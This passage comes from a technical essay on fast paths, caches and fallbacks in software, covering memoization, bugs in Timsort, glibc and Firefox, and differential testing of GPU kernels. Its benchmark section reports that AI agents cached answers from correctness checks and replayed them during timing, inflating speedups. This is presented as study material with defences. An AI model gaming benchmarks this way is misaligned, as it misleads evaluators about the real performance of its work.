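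The lookup also prevents wrong results. A kernel written for N = 4,096 may read the wrong data when N is 5,120, but the dispatcher never sends it a matrix of that size. Benchmark submissions often consist of the specialized kernel alone, and researchers disagree about whether fixing the dimensions is legitimate there.

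## Memoization, caches and stored answers

Program 2 stores the answer for one list and returns it whenever that list comes up. Plenty of ordinary software does this on a larger scale. Memoization means storing the result of a computation under its input and returning that result when the same input recurs.

Michie (1968), in *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning*, proposed memoization as a simple way for computers to learn from experience. Michie distinguishes a function from both the rule for computing it and a table of its values, so a computer can use whichever is more convenient at the time. Popplestone (1998), in a summary with the same title, quotes the design, in which each function has a "rule part" that does the computing and a "rote part" that is a lookup table. Every computation by rule adds an entry to the table. Michie's example computes factorials, and its table has room for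 100 entries.

The rule is the general path, the lookup is the fast path, and the guard checks whether the input is in the table. The guard accepts more inputs as the table fills.

### Counting the calls

Fibonacci numbers start with 0 and 1, and each later number is the sum of the two before it. This function computes them with a table:

```python
table = {}

def fib(n):
    if n in table:
        return table[n]
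    if n < 2:
        result = n
    else:
        result = fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
    table[n] = result
    return result
```

Without the table, `fib(5)` would call `fib(4)` and `fib(3)`, and `fib(4)` would call `fib(3)` again. The program would compute `fib(3)` twice, `fib(2)` three times and `fib(1)` five times. With the table, it computes each value once and looks up the repeats.

| | Calls without a table | Calls with a table | Lookups among these |
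|---|---|---|---|
| `fib(5)` | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| `fib(10)` | 177 | 19 | 8 |
| `fib(30)` | 2,692,537 | 59 | 28 |

Starting with an empty table, the memoized version makes 2n − 1 calls. The plain version makes 2 × fib(n + 1) − 1, which grows by about 60% each time n increases by one.

All of this saving comes within a single request for a Fibonacci number. Computing 5!, by contrast, uses each smaller factorial only once, so Michie's table saves nothing on the first request. If the program later computes 6!, the table reduces the work to one multiplication. The disputes about caching in benchmarks concern this second kind of saving, where one request reuses work from an earlier one.

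### When a stored result is right

Suppose the table starts empty and only the general path adds to it. Every lookup then returns what the general path returned earlier for the same key. This is the right answer if the general path was right and three conditions hold:

1. The result depends only on the input, and returning it is all the function does.
2. The key captures everything about the input that affects the result.
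3. The program drops an entry when something it depends on changes.

Python has a built-in memoization tool called `lru_cache`. *bpo-35300*, a change to the tool's documentation, advises against using it for functions with side effects, functions like `time()` and `random()` that should give a new result on each call, and functions that need to create a separate modifiable object each time. For example, if a memoized sort returns the stored list itself and the caller appends a 10, the next caller to sort the same input gets a list with an extra 10 at the end.

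The second condition can fail when two different inputs are equal, because `lru_cache` by default generally treats equal arguments as the same key. Suppose a memoized Python function divides its argument by 7, and the program calls it first with the floating-point number 3.0 and then with the equal `Decimal` 3.0. `Decimal` normally keeps 28 digits, but the second call gets the stored floating-point answer, which is accurate to only about 16. The documentation for backports.functools_lru_cache, a version for older Python releases, describes an option that stores results separately for each type.

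A shop's program that stores each product's price including tax illustrates the third condition. When the tax rate changes, the program has to drop the stored prices, unless the rate is part of the key. If the programmer misses even one place where the rate can change, the program can give wrong answers, as in the HP-UX example. Dropping an entry too early affects only speed, because the general path can compute it again. The same is true of the limit of 100 entries in Michie's example.

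### Three tables with the same contents

Now put a table in front of merge sort, with `[1, 4, 4, 7, 9]` stored as the answer for `[9, 4, 7, 4, 1]`. That entry could have three different origins:

- The program sorted the list earlier in the same run and stored the result.
- Before release, a developer ran the same merge sort on some common lists and saved the results.
- The program's author copied the expected output from the test suite.

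The three tables may be identical in memory, so the program returns the same answer for this list with any of them. The source of the answer matters when the table gains another entry or the merge sort has a bug.

| | Stored during the run | Computed beforehand | Copied from the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of an entry for `[3, 1, 2]` | Merge sort | Merge sort | Another expected output |
| Stored answer for `[9, 4, 7, 4, 1]` if merge sort loses duplicates | `[1, 4, 7, 9]` | `[1, 4, 7, 9]` | `[1, 4, 4, 7, 9]` |
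| Effect of repairing merge sort | Entry stays wrong until the program clears the table or restarts | Entry stays wrong until someone rebuilds the table | None |

If merge sort fills the table, any reason to trust merge sort is also a reason to trust a new entry. A proof that the sorting code is correct would cover both `[3, 1, 2]` and `[9, 4, 7, 4, 1]`. If the table is copied from expected outputs, then even if the existing entries are all right, they are no evidence that the next one will be, because its reliability depends on whoever supplied the expected output.

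Each entry also depends on the code that computed it, so repairing faulty code does not correct the wrong answers already in the table. In a recursive function, one wrong entry can make others wrong. If the Fibonacci table stores 2 instead of 1 for `fib(2)`, `fib(5)` returns 8 instead of 5.

A copied answer can be right where the general path is wrong, as in Program 3. In Program 2, the stored answer and the general path agree, so the only clue to where the stored answer came from is which inputs are on the list. A developer who computes answers beforehand also has to choose inputs, but can choose the ones users send often.

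Michie did see a use for tables that don't come from the rule. The rule could modify itself to agree better with the table, and Popplestone counts data mining as an example. A programmer can likewise use expected outputs to work out a general method, but Program 3 uses its copied answer only to avoid running a method that doesn't work.

### Replaying answers in timed benchmarks

Benchmarks for GPU kernels typically check a kernel's output and then time it over many repeated runs. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 tasks that times each kernel over 50 runs, after 10 warm-up runs, and does this three times. A program can exploit the repetition by computing the answer during the correctness check, storing it, and only copying it out during the timed runs. If the computation takes 1 millisecond and the copy takes 0.01 milliseconds, the kernel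 appears 100 times as fast as it is.

When Lin and colleagues ran their own AI agents on the benchmark, they caught 67 submissions doing this, or 1.6% of the total. They rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) for exploits of all kinds. These counts include only what their checks detected, so the true numbers could be higher.

*CUDA-L1* reports a similar strategy from training. The model wrote kernels that stored each result under the memory address of the input. When a later input had the same address, the kernel returned the stored result.

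An address is an unsafe key because the numbers stored there can change. Suppose a program fills an array with numbers, calls the kernel, overwrites the array with new numbers and calls the kernel again. The address still matches, so the kernel returns the answer for the old numbers. The same thing can happen if the program frees the array and the system later gives that address to a different array. To make the address a safe key, the program would have to drop the stored answer whenever anything wrote to that memory, and an ordinary kernel can't detect those writes.

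A test that puts new numbers at a previously used memory address should therefore expose the cache. *CUDA-L1* reports that a few cases passed anyway because the old answer was within the permitted error. This can happen when the output hardly depends on the particular input numbers. For example, the average of a million random numbers between 0 and 1 is almost always within 0.001 of 0.5. If the tolerance is 0.01, the average of one such array will pass as the average of another.

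Some benchmarks never put new numbers at an old address during timing, so the fault doesn't show. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote kernels for parts of a language model, and the test program kept the same input addresses from run to run. An agent responded by adding a cache keyed by the identity of the input array, and the reported speedup on one task rose above 1,000x. After the researchers banned such caches, the final kernel for that task was about 93 times as fast as the PyTorch reference.

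Lin and colleagues defend against caches keyed by memory address by copying the inputs before each timed run and shifting their addresses by 256 bytes. But a copy holds the same numbers as the original, so a cache keyed by those numbers could still find a match. They also check correctness on several sets of random inputs, and they rely on a language model that reads the submitted code to catch less obvious forms of caching.

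### A correct cache can still spoil the measurement

A cache is sound if it is keyed by the full contents of the input. On a repeated input, it could also easily beat the fastest kernel that actually does the multiplication. Comparing two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices with stored copies takes about 34 million comparisons, while multiplying them in the standard way takes about 69 billion multiplications.

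Such a program satisfies both readings of the criterion, because it contains a correct general path and the whole program is correct on every input. But the timing doesn't measure how fast it multiplies, because in the timed runs it only looks up a stored answer. In the earlier formula, p is the share of inputs that take the fast path. Repeating one input makes p equal to 1 after the first run. If inputs never repeat in ordinary use, p is 0, and the cache only adds work and takes up memory.

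The same problem can affect ordinary programming tasks. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) measures the speed of AI-written solutions in seven languages. On one problem, the median Python solution took about 51 times as long as the median C++ solution. If a benchmark called each solution repeatedly on one input, and only the Python solution cached its result, Python could look faster than C++. *PerfArena* avoids this mistake by comparing solutions only within a language, but a caching solution would still have an advantage over others in the same language if an input were repeated.

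### When reuse across calls is fair

Storing results between calls is good engineering if the same inputs recur in use. A web server can store a finished page instead of building it again for every visitor. It's also reasonable to store only the part of the work that stays the same. FFTW keeps its plan for a transform of 1,000 numbers because the plan depends on how many numbers there are, not on their values. A trained language model's weights stay fixed while its input changes, so a program might rearrange the weights once and reuse that copy. It would still have to multiply them by the new data each time.

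*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that asks AI agents to speed up real Python libraries on 498 tasks. The agents often added caches and shortcuts for particular inputs, while human experts tended to make the general computation more efficient. Some agents also tried to keep results from one timing run to the next. The benchmark now rejects such solutions, but it still allows a cache that saves time within one run, as in the Fibonacci example.

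Another approach is to test the kernel in a setting where its inputs change. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs kernels inside a working AI model for thousands of calls, and later operations immediately use their outputs. A kernel that returns old results soon makes the model's answers inaccurate and fails the accuracy test.

Other researchers rely on written rules. The task prompt in *CUDA-L1* forbids the model to "cache or reuse previous results". The specification for *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for AI processors called NPUs, classifies reusing stale outputs and making behavior depend on an input's identity as reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues instead require test inputs to resemble real use and not to guarantee that a shortcut succeeds. Timing a kernel on one repeated input would break that rule if inputs rarely repeat in practice.

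To settle the matter in advance, a task should state:

- whether the program may keep anything between calls, and how much memory it may use
- which inputs stay the same and which ones change
- how often whole inputs repeat in the intended use
- whether the score includes the first call, when the cache is empty

Luo and colleagues adopted a rule that lets agents use a cache if it would work in real deployment, but requires them to report separate times for inputs the cache doesn't hold (cold) and inputs it does (warm). Suppose a kernel takes 1 millisecond without a cache. With one, it takes 1.05 milliseconds cold and 0.05 warm. The cache then saves time overall if more than 5% of calls repeat a stored input, so a user who knows how often that happens can decide whether to keep it.

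## Failures of guards and of fallbacks that rarely run

A program with a special case can go wrong in three places. The guard may let in inputs that the fast path can't handle, the fast path may be wrong on the inputs it was written for, or the general path may be wrong on the inputs left over. The first two both violate the fast-path condition, but the first needs a stricter guard and the second needs a correction to the fast path itself. All three have happened in respected software, and some of the errors went unnoticed for decades.

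### Timsort's check on pending runs

Timsort, the stable sort in Python and Java, splits a list into ordered runs and merges them. It keeps the lengths of the runs that are still waiting on a stack, with the newest last. For any three neighboring lengths A, B and C, it tries to maintain two rules:

```
A > B + C
B > C
```

The rules limit how many runs can be waiting. The newest run may be short, but in Java the runs before it, going backward, must have lengths of at least 16, 17, 34, 52, 87 and so on. From 34 on, each minimum is one more than the sum of the previous two, so the minimums grow by about 60% per step, and 40 places are enough for the longest array Java allows. Java therefore reserved 40 places for long arrays and fewer for shorter ones.

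Whenever Timsort adds a run, it checks the last three lengths and merges two neighboring runs if either rule fails. It repeats this until the last three lengths pass. Suppose the stack holds 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a run of 30 arrives:

| Lengths on the stack | Check | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 80, 25, 20, 30 | 25 is less than 20 + 30 | Merge 25 and 20 |
| 120, 80, 45, 30 | 80 is more than 45 + 30, and 45 is more than 30 | Stop |

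The first three lengths now break the rule, because 120 is less than 80 + 45. The merge turned 25 into 45, and the check didn't go back far enough to include 120.

The list is still sorted correctly if there is room on the stack. But when the rule fails repeatedly, more runs can be waiting than Java has places for. The worst case for an array of 67,108,864 elements needs 41 places, and the program crashes when it reaches the 41st.

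Java's developers had already seen a crash like this. After a bug report, they raised the number of places for medium-sized arrays from 19 to 24 and marked the problem as fixed. The larger number was enough for those arrays, but the merging code still broke the rule it was meant to maintain.

De Gouw and de Boer describe how their team found the real cause in 2015. The team had proved two simpler sorting programs correct with a verification tool called KeY and chose Java's Timsort as a harder challenge. The proof failed because the program was wrong. They found the problem within an afternoon, just by writing the rule down precisely. Python's version had contained the same mistake since 2002.

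The team's fix extends the check to the last four lengths. In the example, Timsort would compare 120 with 80 + 45 and continue merging. The team proved that the new version never runs out of places on the stack, and found it practically as fast as the old one. Python adopted the fix, while Java's developers kept the old rule and enlarged the stack again.

The check on the last three lengths acts as a guard. When it passes, Timsort stops merging and relies on the whole stack obeying the rules. The guard is unsound because earlier lengths can still break them. Ordinary testing was unlikely to expose this after Java enlarged the stack for medium-sized arrays, because the smallest list that still caused a crash had more than 67 million elements in an unusual arrangement.

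### The backup sort in the GNU C library

The `qsort` function in glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, is normally a merge sort despite its name. Merge sort needs temporary memory, and until late 2023 glibc switched to quicksort if the temporary array would be too large for the machine or if a memory request failed. Small arrays never reached quicksort, because glibc always had room for up to 1,024 bytes of temporary data.

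The security company Qualys found that this quicksort could read and write memory outside the array (*Out-of-bounds read & write in the glibc's qsort()*, 2024). After dividing the array into very small pieces, quicksort finished with an insertion sort, which first moved the smallest element to the front. The problem came from a shortcut in the next step: the insertion sort slid other elements to the left without checking for the start of the array, because no element should compare as less than the smallest one.

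That reasoning fails if the caller supplies an inconsistent comparison function. Many programmers compare two integers by returning a − b, with a negative result meaning that a comes first. Suppose a is −2,147,483,648, the smallest 32-bit integer, and b is 0. Then a − b is correctly negative, but b − a is too large for a 32-bit integer and typically wraps around to −2,147,483,648, which is also negative. Each number counts as less than the other, so an element can move past the front of the array.

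Qualys's researchers tested this with arrays of zeros that contained one copy of the smallest integer. They put a random value on each side of the array and checked whether sorting changed either value. It never did, however many arrays they tried. When they read the source code, they realized they had been testing only merge sort. They then limited the program's memory so that `qsort` had to use quicksort, and the values outside the array began to change almost immediately.

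The fault dated back to at least September 1992, the date of the oldest version Qualys could find. Qualys went looking for it because of a 2002 entry in the change history of Postfix, a mail server, about crashes in another system's `qsort`. When Qualys contacted glibc's developers in December 2023, the developers had already found and fixed the missing check. They had been replacing merge sort with introsort, and Qualys suspects that they noticed the problem because the insertion sort was now running in ordinary use.

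It is debatable whether the old quicksort was incorrect. The C standard leaves the result undefined if the comparison function is inconsistent, so glibc's security team attributes the fault to the programs that call `qsort`. By that standard, Qualys had not found a valid input on which the fallback failed. But merge sort tolerated the same comparison functions without corrupting memory, so a program with such a function could run safely for years and fail only when memory ran short. Samba, a file-sharing program, had its own sort function with the same weakness, and some of its comparison functions were also inconsistent. Samba developer Douglas Bagnall told Qualys in June 2024 that both problems had been fixed.

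The fallback has since changed twice. Zanella (2023), in *stdlib: Remove use of mergesort on qsort*, replaced merge sort with introsort. Zanella (2024) brought merge sort back less than three months later, because programs relied on it to keep equal elements in their original order, although the C standard doesn't require this. The fallback is now heapsort, which doesn't keep that order, so a program that depends on the order can still misbehave when memory runs out.

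Qualys said in February 2024 that it had not reviewed the new fallback. On a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2024), a glibc maintainer offered to try to make all the tests cover both merge sort and heapsort. The old fallback had caused trouble because hardly anything ran it, and its replacement was released before all the tests ran it.

### Guards that compilers weakened or removed

Smith, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Icarus*, analyze an unsound guard present in Firefox from July 2020 to January 2021. It affected typed arrays, JavaScript arrays that hold numbers of a single type in one block of memory. Firefox's inline cache reads a typed array's length quickly by loading it from a fixed position in the object.

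The usual guard compares the object's shape with the cached one, and a match shows that the object is a typed array. If one place in the program received objects of many shapes, Firefox could use a broader guard that checked only that looking up `length` on the object would lead to the built-in function for typed arrays.

JavaScript objects can inherit properties from other objects, so an ordinary object can inherit that built-in function without having a typed array's memory layout. Such an object passed the broader guard, and the fast path then read whatever was stored beyond the end of the object and treated it as a length. The general path would have called the function, which checks the object's type and would have raised an error.

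The broader guard came from a helper function that several parts of the compiler shared, and it was safe everywhere else. Knowing which function `length` leads to is enough to call that function safely, but not to read memory directly. Whether a guard is sound depends on the fast path it protects, so reusing it in front of different code can create a bug.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, discovered the problem internally. Bugs like this had been hard to find with its fuzzers (tools that generate many test programs) because the faulty code appeared only in very specific circumstances. According to Smith and colleagues, attackers exploited a similar mismatch in V8 in 2023. qriousec's *CVE-2025-14325* describes another type error, which security researchers found in Firefox's inline caches by AI-assisted fuzzing.

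Compilers can also remove a guard because they wrongly conclude that it isn't needed. They use range analysis to work out the smallest and largest values a variable can have. If `i` is always between 0 and 9, for example, reading element `i` of a ten-element array needs no bounds check. In a comment on a Firefox test, which is available on Searchfox, Mozilla's code search site, the developers explain how a mistake in this analysis removed an overflow check:

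| Operation | Actual result | Result according to range analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | −2,147,483,648 |
| Add 2,147,483,647 | 2,147,483,647 | −1 |
| Add 5 | 2,147,483,652 | 4 |

The compiler got the first result wrong and used it to calculate that the last addition would give 4. Since 4 fits in a 32-bit integer, it left out the overflow check on that addition. The actual sum doesn't fit, so the program produced −2,147,483,644.

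*Towards a Verified Range Analysis for JavaScript JITs* (Brown, Renner and colleagues, 2020) describes an off-by-one bug in V8's range for `indexOf`, which finds the position of one string inside another. V8 set the upper limit of the range to one less than the maximum length of a string. That is correct when the search text has at least one character, but JavaScript can also find the empty string at the very end, where the position equals the length. V8 could therefore remove a bounds check that was still necessary.

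Brown and colleagues also found a mistake in Firefox's analysis of `Math.ceil`, which rounds up. JavaScript distinguishes 0 from −0, and rounding −0.5 up gives −0, but the analysis didn't allow for this. The mistake had been there for six years, and Firefox's more than 140,000 tests had not exposed it. The team's first fix was also wrong, and their verification tool rejected it. Meurer (2018) corrected a similar problem with −0 in another V8 function in September, and a further correction followed in November. In a Firefox bug report, the developer nbp suspected that everyone who had changed the range analysis code had introduced errors, and wanted at least two people to review it carefully.

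In all of these cases, the fast code was right for the values its authors had in mind. Smith and colleagues also reproduced a Firefox bug in which the fast path itself was wrong. The code for shifting the bits of an integer could overwrite a register that was still in use, so it could go wrong even on integers, the type it was written for.

### Recovery code in distributed systems

Programs that run on many machines need code to handle errors such as a lost connection or a crashed server. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly chosen failures that users had reported in five such systems, including the databases Cassandra and HBase. It classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

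In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that need not have been fatal and then handled it badly. The share was only 25% among the other failures. Yuan and colleagues break down the catastrophic ones like this:

| Problem | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The program ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The program shut down in response to too broad a class of errors | 8% |
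| The error-handling code was unfinished, with a note such as "TODO" | 2% |
| Another mistake that any test running the faulty code would have exposed | 23% |
| A more complex mistake in handling the error | 34% |
| A cause other than bad error handling | 8% |

One of the unfinished handlers was in Hadoop MapReduce, a system for processing large amounts of data. It ran only after a rare restart, and a user then had to log in to 4,000 machines to stop the leftover processes.

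Yuan and colleagues studied only failures, not the errors that the systems handled correctly, so the 92% figure doesn't mean that most error-handling code is faulty. The systems are also designed to survive the loss of individual parts, so a failure that affects everyone has usually got past the recovery code. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures, even though all five systems were mature and widely used, and their developers had already tested them heavily.

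Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson argues against rarely used fallbacks altogether in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, which Amazon published in 2019. The article grew out of an internal document from 2006, according to his blog. Its main example is an outage of Amazon's shopping website around 2001. The site had started to show shipping speeds for every product. The database couldn't handle that many requests, so each web server kept a cache. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly.

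This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and every server queried the database at once. The database locked up, which brought down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses used the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping speeds.

The fallback would have returned the right shipping speed for any single request, and a test on one server with its cache switched off would have found no problem. It failed because it couldn't do the cache's job for all the servers at once, which was why the team had built the cache.

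Gabrielson also discusses a program that tries a second way of getting memory when the first one fails, a situation similar to `qsort`'s. Gabrielson objects that low-memory conditions are hard to reproduce in a test, that the fallback may slow a struggling machine further, and that the programmers may have forgotten how it works by the time it first runs. The first objection is weaker for `qsort`, since Qualys could trigger the fallback with a single command that limited memory. Before Qualys, nobody seems to have tried that with a bad comparison function.

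Amazon prefers to make the main code more reliable or to let the calling program retry. If a fallback is essential, Gabrielson recommends running it all the time, for instance by computing both answers and choosing between them at random. Computing both would defeat the purpose of most fast paths, which exist to avoid the slower computation. Gabrielson also asks why a team would keep the main path if the fallback is more reliable. A sorting library keeps both insertion sort and merge sort because each is faster at different lengths. The argument against fallbacks is strongest for those that start only when something has broken.

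### Which part failed

| Failure | Faulty part | What determines which code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Timsort's merging rule | Guard | Lengths of the waiting runs |
| Length of typed arrays in Firefox | Guard | Kind of object |
| Missing overflow check in Firefox | Guard, which the compiler removed | Range the compiler worked out |
| Integer shift in Firefox | Fast path | Type of value |
| glibc's `qsort` | General path, if it should tolerate bad comparison functions | Available memory |
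| Most catastrophic failures in the study by Yuan and colleagues | General path | Whether an operation reports an error |
| Amazon's outage | General path, which was too slow for the load | Whether the cache is working |

The typed array bug is the closest to an input-keyed special case. Firefox created the fast path after receiving an input for which the path was correct, but the guard then admitted other inputs for which the path was wrong. Program 4 fails in the same way.

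The resemblance is weaker in the other examples. Timsort applies the same merging rule to every list. The choice of path in `qsort` depended on the size of the array and the state of the machine, but not on the values in the array, so it could not have singled out a particular list of numbers. The resemblance is weakest for error handlers, because they are usually meant to recover from a problem, not to compute the same answer by another method.

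### A fallback that nobody has checked

The typed-array bug poses the same problem for the criterion as Program 4, but the `qsort` bug poses a different one. For three decades, anyone who read glibc's source could see a complete sort that served as the fallback for the merge sort, and a comment described it only as slower. Even Qualys, which was looking for this kind of fault, unknowingly tested the wrong routine first.

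The statement "a correct general path still exists" therefore combines two claims that need different evidence. A reviewer can confirm that the path exists by reading the code, but often just assumes that it is correct. A long record of successful use is very weak evidence that a fallback is correct if it hardly ever runs, as with heapsort in libc++. Someone has to prove the fallback correct or test it by forcing it to run on the kind of input that causes trouble. Qualys needed both a memory limit and a bad comparison function. For a fallback like Amazon's, the tests would also need a realistic load.

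A wrong fallback is not enough to show test overfitting, though. The developers of these systems weren't trying to score better on a fixed set of tests, and none of the faults helped the software pass a test. A wrong fallback in an AI-written kernel may be the same kind of honest mistake. In a narrow sense, any bug that survives testing makes a program do slightly better on its tests than on other inputs, because the developers would have fixed it if a test had failed, but calling all such bugs overfitting would make the term useless.

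A special case is more suspicious if it hides the fault on a test, as the stored answer does in Program 3. It also matters how easily the author could have found the fault. Timsort crashed only on enormous lists with a very unusual pattern of runs, while Program 3 gives the wrong answer for `[2, 2]`.

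## Testing specialized code against a reference implementation

Qualys exposed the fault in glibc's quicksort by forcing it to run and watching two values next to the array. That works for memory errors, but finding wrong answers requires knowing the right ones, which nobody can work out by hand for millions of random inputs. Differential testing avoids this by running two implementations on the same inputs and reporting any difference. If the specification allows only one answer, a difference proves that at least one implementation is wrong. One of the two is often a reference implementation, a trusted and usually slower program whose output defines the right answer.

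### Comparing compilers

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer company Digital used this method on C compilers. A generator wrote random C programs, and scripts ran each one through several compilers and compared the results. Random characters tested very little because compilers rejected them almost immediately, so the team worked up through seven levels of input, ending with programs that obey all the rules of C and print the values of their variables. One bug they found made a compiler treat `if (1.1)` as false, and another made a compiler reject the valid expression `1 == 1 == 1`.

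Two correct compilers can produce different results because C doesn't specify the results of some operations. When two compilers disagreed, the scripts ran the program again with a check on every arithmetic operation, and discarded the program if a check failed. Another script then shortened the program by deleting one statement or declaration at a time, undoing any deletion that made the problem disappear. This typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, although it could take 10,000 compilations.

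Yang, Chen and colleagues built a much more capable generator, Csmith, which they describe in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). It produces complex programs while avoiding the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC, for example, compiled a comparison of 1 and 255 so that 1 came out larger. The team even found wrong-code bugs in the unproved parts of CompCert, the C compiler with a correctness proof.

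With three or more compilers, a majority vote on their outputs suggests which one is wrong. The vote can mislead if most of them share a mistake, and if they all share it, their outputs match and comparing them misses the mistake.

A JavaScript engine can serve as its own reference, since it contains both an interpreter and a JIT compiler. In *Jit-Picking*, Bernhard, Scharnowski and colleagues (2022) compared the two on generated programs and found 32 bugs that were not publicly known. *DUMPLING* describes a tool that compares the state of the compiled program with the state of the interpreter at points where the compiled code might deoptimize, so it can find an error before the error affects the output.

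### A procedure for code with a guard

A tester can treat any guarded program in the same way, provided there is some means of calling each path separately:

1. Read the guard and choose inputs on both sides of its boundary. For Program 1, which uses insertion sort up to 16 elements, these are lists of 15, 16 and 17. For Program 4, they are lists of 4,999, 5,000 and 5,001.
2. Vary everything the guard doesn't check. For Program 4, the lists of 5,000 should include shuffled ones and ones with repeated values.
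3. Run the whole program on these inputs and on random ones, and compare the results with a reference.
4. Force the guard to fail, so that the general path runs on every input, and compare again.
5. Run both paths on the same inputs wherever both should work. With a speed-only guard, this includes inputs that the guard would normally send to the general path.
6. Count how many times each path ran, to confirm that the tests reached both.

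With a trusted sort as the reference, the four sorting programs give these results:

| Program | Whole program | Guard forced to fail | Fast path against general path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | Agree |
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Agree |
| 3 | Wrong on `[2, 2]` | Wrong on `[2, 2]` | Disagree on `[9, 4, 7, 4, 1]` |
| 4 | Wrong on a shuffled list of 5,000 | Correct | Disagree on a shuffled list of 5,000 |

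Forcing the guard to fail checks only the presence reading, so Program 4 passes. Comparing outputs exposes Program 4 only if the list has length 5,000. A tester picking lengths at random from 0 to 10,000 would need about 30,000 lists for a 95% chance of trying that length at least once. A tester who has read the guard needs only one shuffled list of length 5,000.

A failure with the guard disabled is a warning to anyone who might change the guard, but it doesn't always mean that users can get a wrong answer, as the variant of Program 1 with two limited routines shows.

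The reference should be independent of both paths if possible, because a fast path derived from the general path can share its errors.

### How KernelBench checks a kernel

Benchmarks for GPU code rely on differential testing too, usually without reading the guard. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, set AI models 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. In each task, the model receives a PyTorch program and writes a replacement that should run faster. The grader then does the following:

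1. It generates five sets of random input values, all with the array dimensions that the task prescribes.
2. It runs both programs on each set and checks that the outputs match within a tolerance.
3. It times both programs, averaging 100 runs after three warm-up runs.

One task, for example, multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. Only the numbers in the matrices change from test to test.

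Ouyang and colleagues chose random testing because no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. To check whether five inputs were enough, they ran 100 AI-written kernels on both 5 and 100 inputs. Fifty kernels were correct on every input, 19 returned wrong values on every input, and the other 31 failed to compile, crashed or returned an array of the wrong shape. The extra inputs therefore made no difference, but all 100 inputs had the same dimensions and came from the same distribution, so the experiment could not reveal errors that depend on either.

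A kernel can also pass a few tests and still fail often. If it fails on a fraction q of such inputs, it passes five independent tests with probability (1 − q)⁵. At 95% confidence, passing all five tests therefore rules out only failure rates above 45%, while passing 100 rules out rates above 3%.

*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to its benchmark, made many tasks larger so that timings would be more reliable. It also lets users draw input values from several distributions, though the standard one is still the default. The developers recommend inspecting high-scoring kernels by hand, because models keep finding new ways around the automatic checks.

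Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found serious problems with the tolerance in the updated version. One task is softmax, which replaces each number x in a row with eˣ divided by the sum of eˣ over the row. The test uses rows of 393,216 numbers between 0 and 1, so no output can be larger than e/393,216, or about 0.000007. Since the grader allows an absolute error of 0.0001, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. A kernel that skipped half the outputs also passed, as did one that stored every value one place too far to the right.

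On another task, the tolerance was too strict. A textbook kernel for multiplying a matrix by a vector failed because its output differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. The outputs differed only because the two programs added about a million products in different orders. When Martínez and Sorensen switched to a summation method that compensates for rounding errors, the largest difference fell to about 0.03.

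### Tests with planted errors

To measure how well a test works, a researcher needs kernels whose faults are already known. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, collected 24 small programs, some of them CPU stand-ins for GPU kernels. Fifteen were correct, and the other nine contained errors that Sarkar planted, based on mistakes documented in AI-written code. A check with one fixed input shape, like KernelBench's, passed all nine faulty programs.

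Sarkar then varied the dimensions, mixing ordinary sizes such as 256 with awkward ones such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025. The reference calculated each answer in 64-bit arithmetic, and each combination of operation and number format had its own tolerance. This test caught all nine faulty programs and passed all 15 correct ones. Sarkar later added one more faulty program and one more correct one, and repeated the test on five types of GPU. The test classified every program correctly on all five.

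One of the planted errors shows why the row length used in a test matters. A softmax kernel may process a row in a block whose length is a power of two, which can leave unused positions at the end. The kernel has to fill these with −∞, because e to the power −∞ is 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The faulty kernel filled them with 0, so each one added e⁰, or 1, to the sum. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the right answer is 1/3 in each position, but the faulty kernel returns 1/4. A row of 256 fills its block, so the error doesn't appear.

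Five of the nine kernels were wrong at almost every size, including one that omitted a factor of 0.5 from a common formula. The fixed-shape check passed them mainly because its tolerance was too loose.

A follow-up paper, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026), compared seven ways of choosing inputs on the 26 programs, ten of which were faulty. Each program ran on eight inputs per method. For the faulty programs, the middle column gives the share of tests that reported a failure.

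| Inputs | Faulty programs failing | Correct programs failing |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme values, including infinity | 99% | 94% |
| Some values replaced by infinity, "not a number" or 0 | 94% | 73% |
| Boundary sizes (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, 32-bit only | 74% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, 16-bit only | 74% | 2% |
| Mixed sizes, default formats | 71% | 0% |
| Regular sizes (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |

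Testing at boundary sizes did best among the methods that raised no false alarms. Tests at regular sizes never caught either softmax error. Sarkar's counts imply that each of the ten faulty programs failed at least once in eight tests at boundary sizes.

Small sizes can also hide errors. One faulty matrix multiplication overwrote its running total instead of adding to it, which does no harm if the sum has only one term. An attention kernel that omitted the division by √D is correct when D is 1. Boundary sizes detected this error in only 25% of tests, compared with 50% for mixed sizes, so a good test suite should include both.

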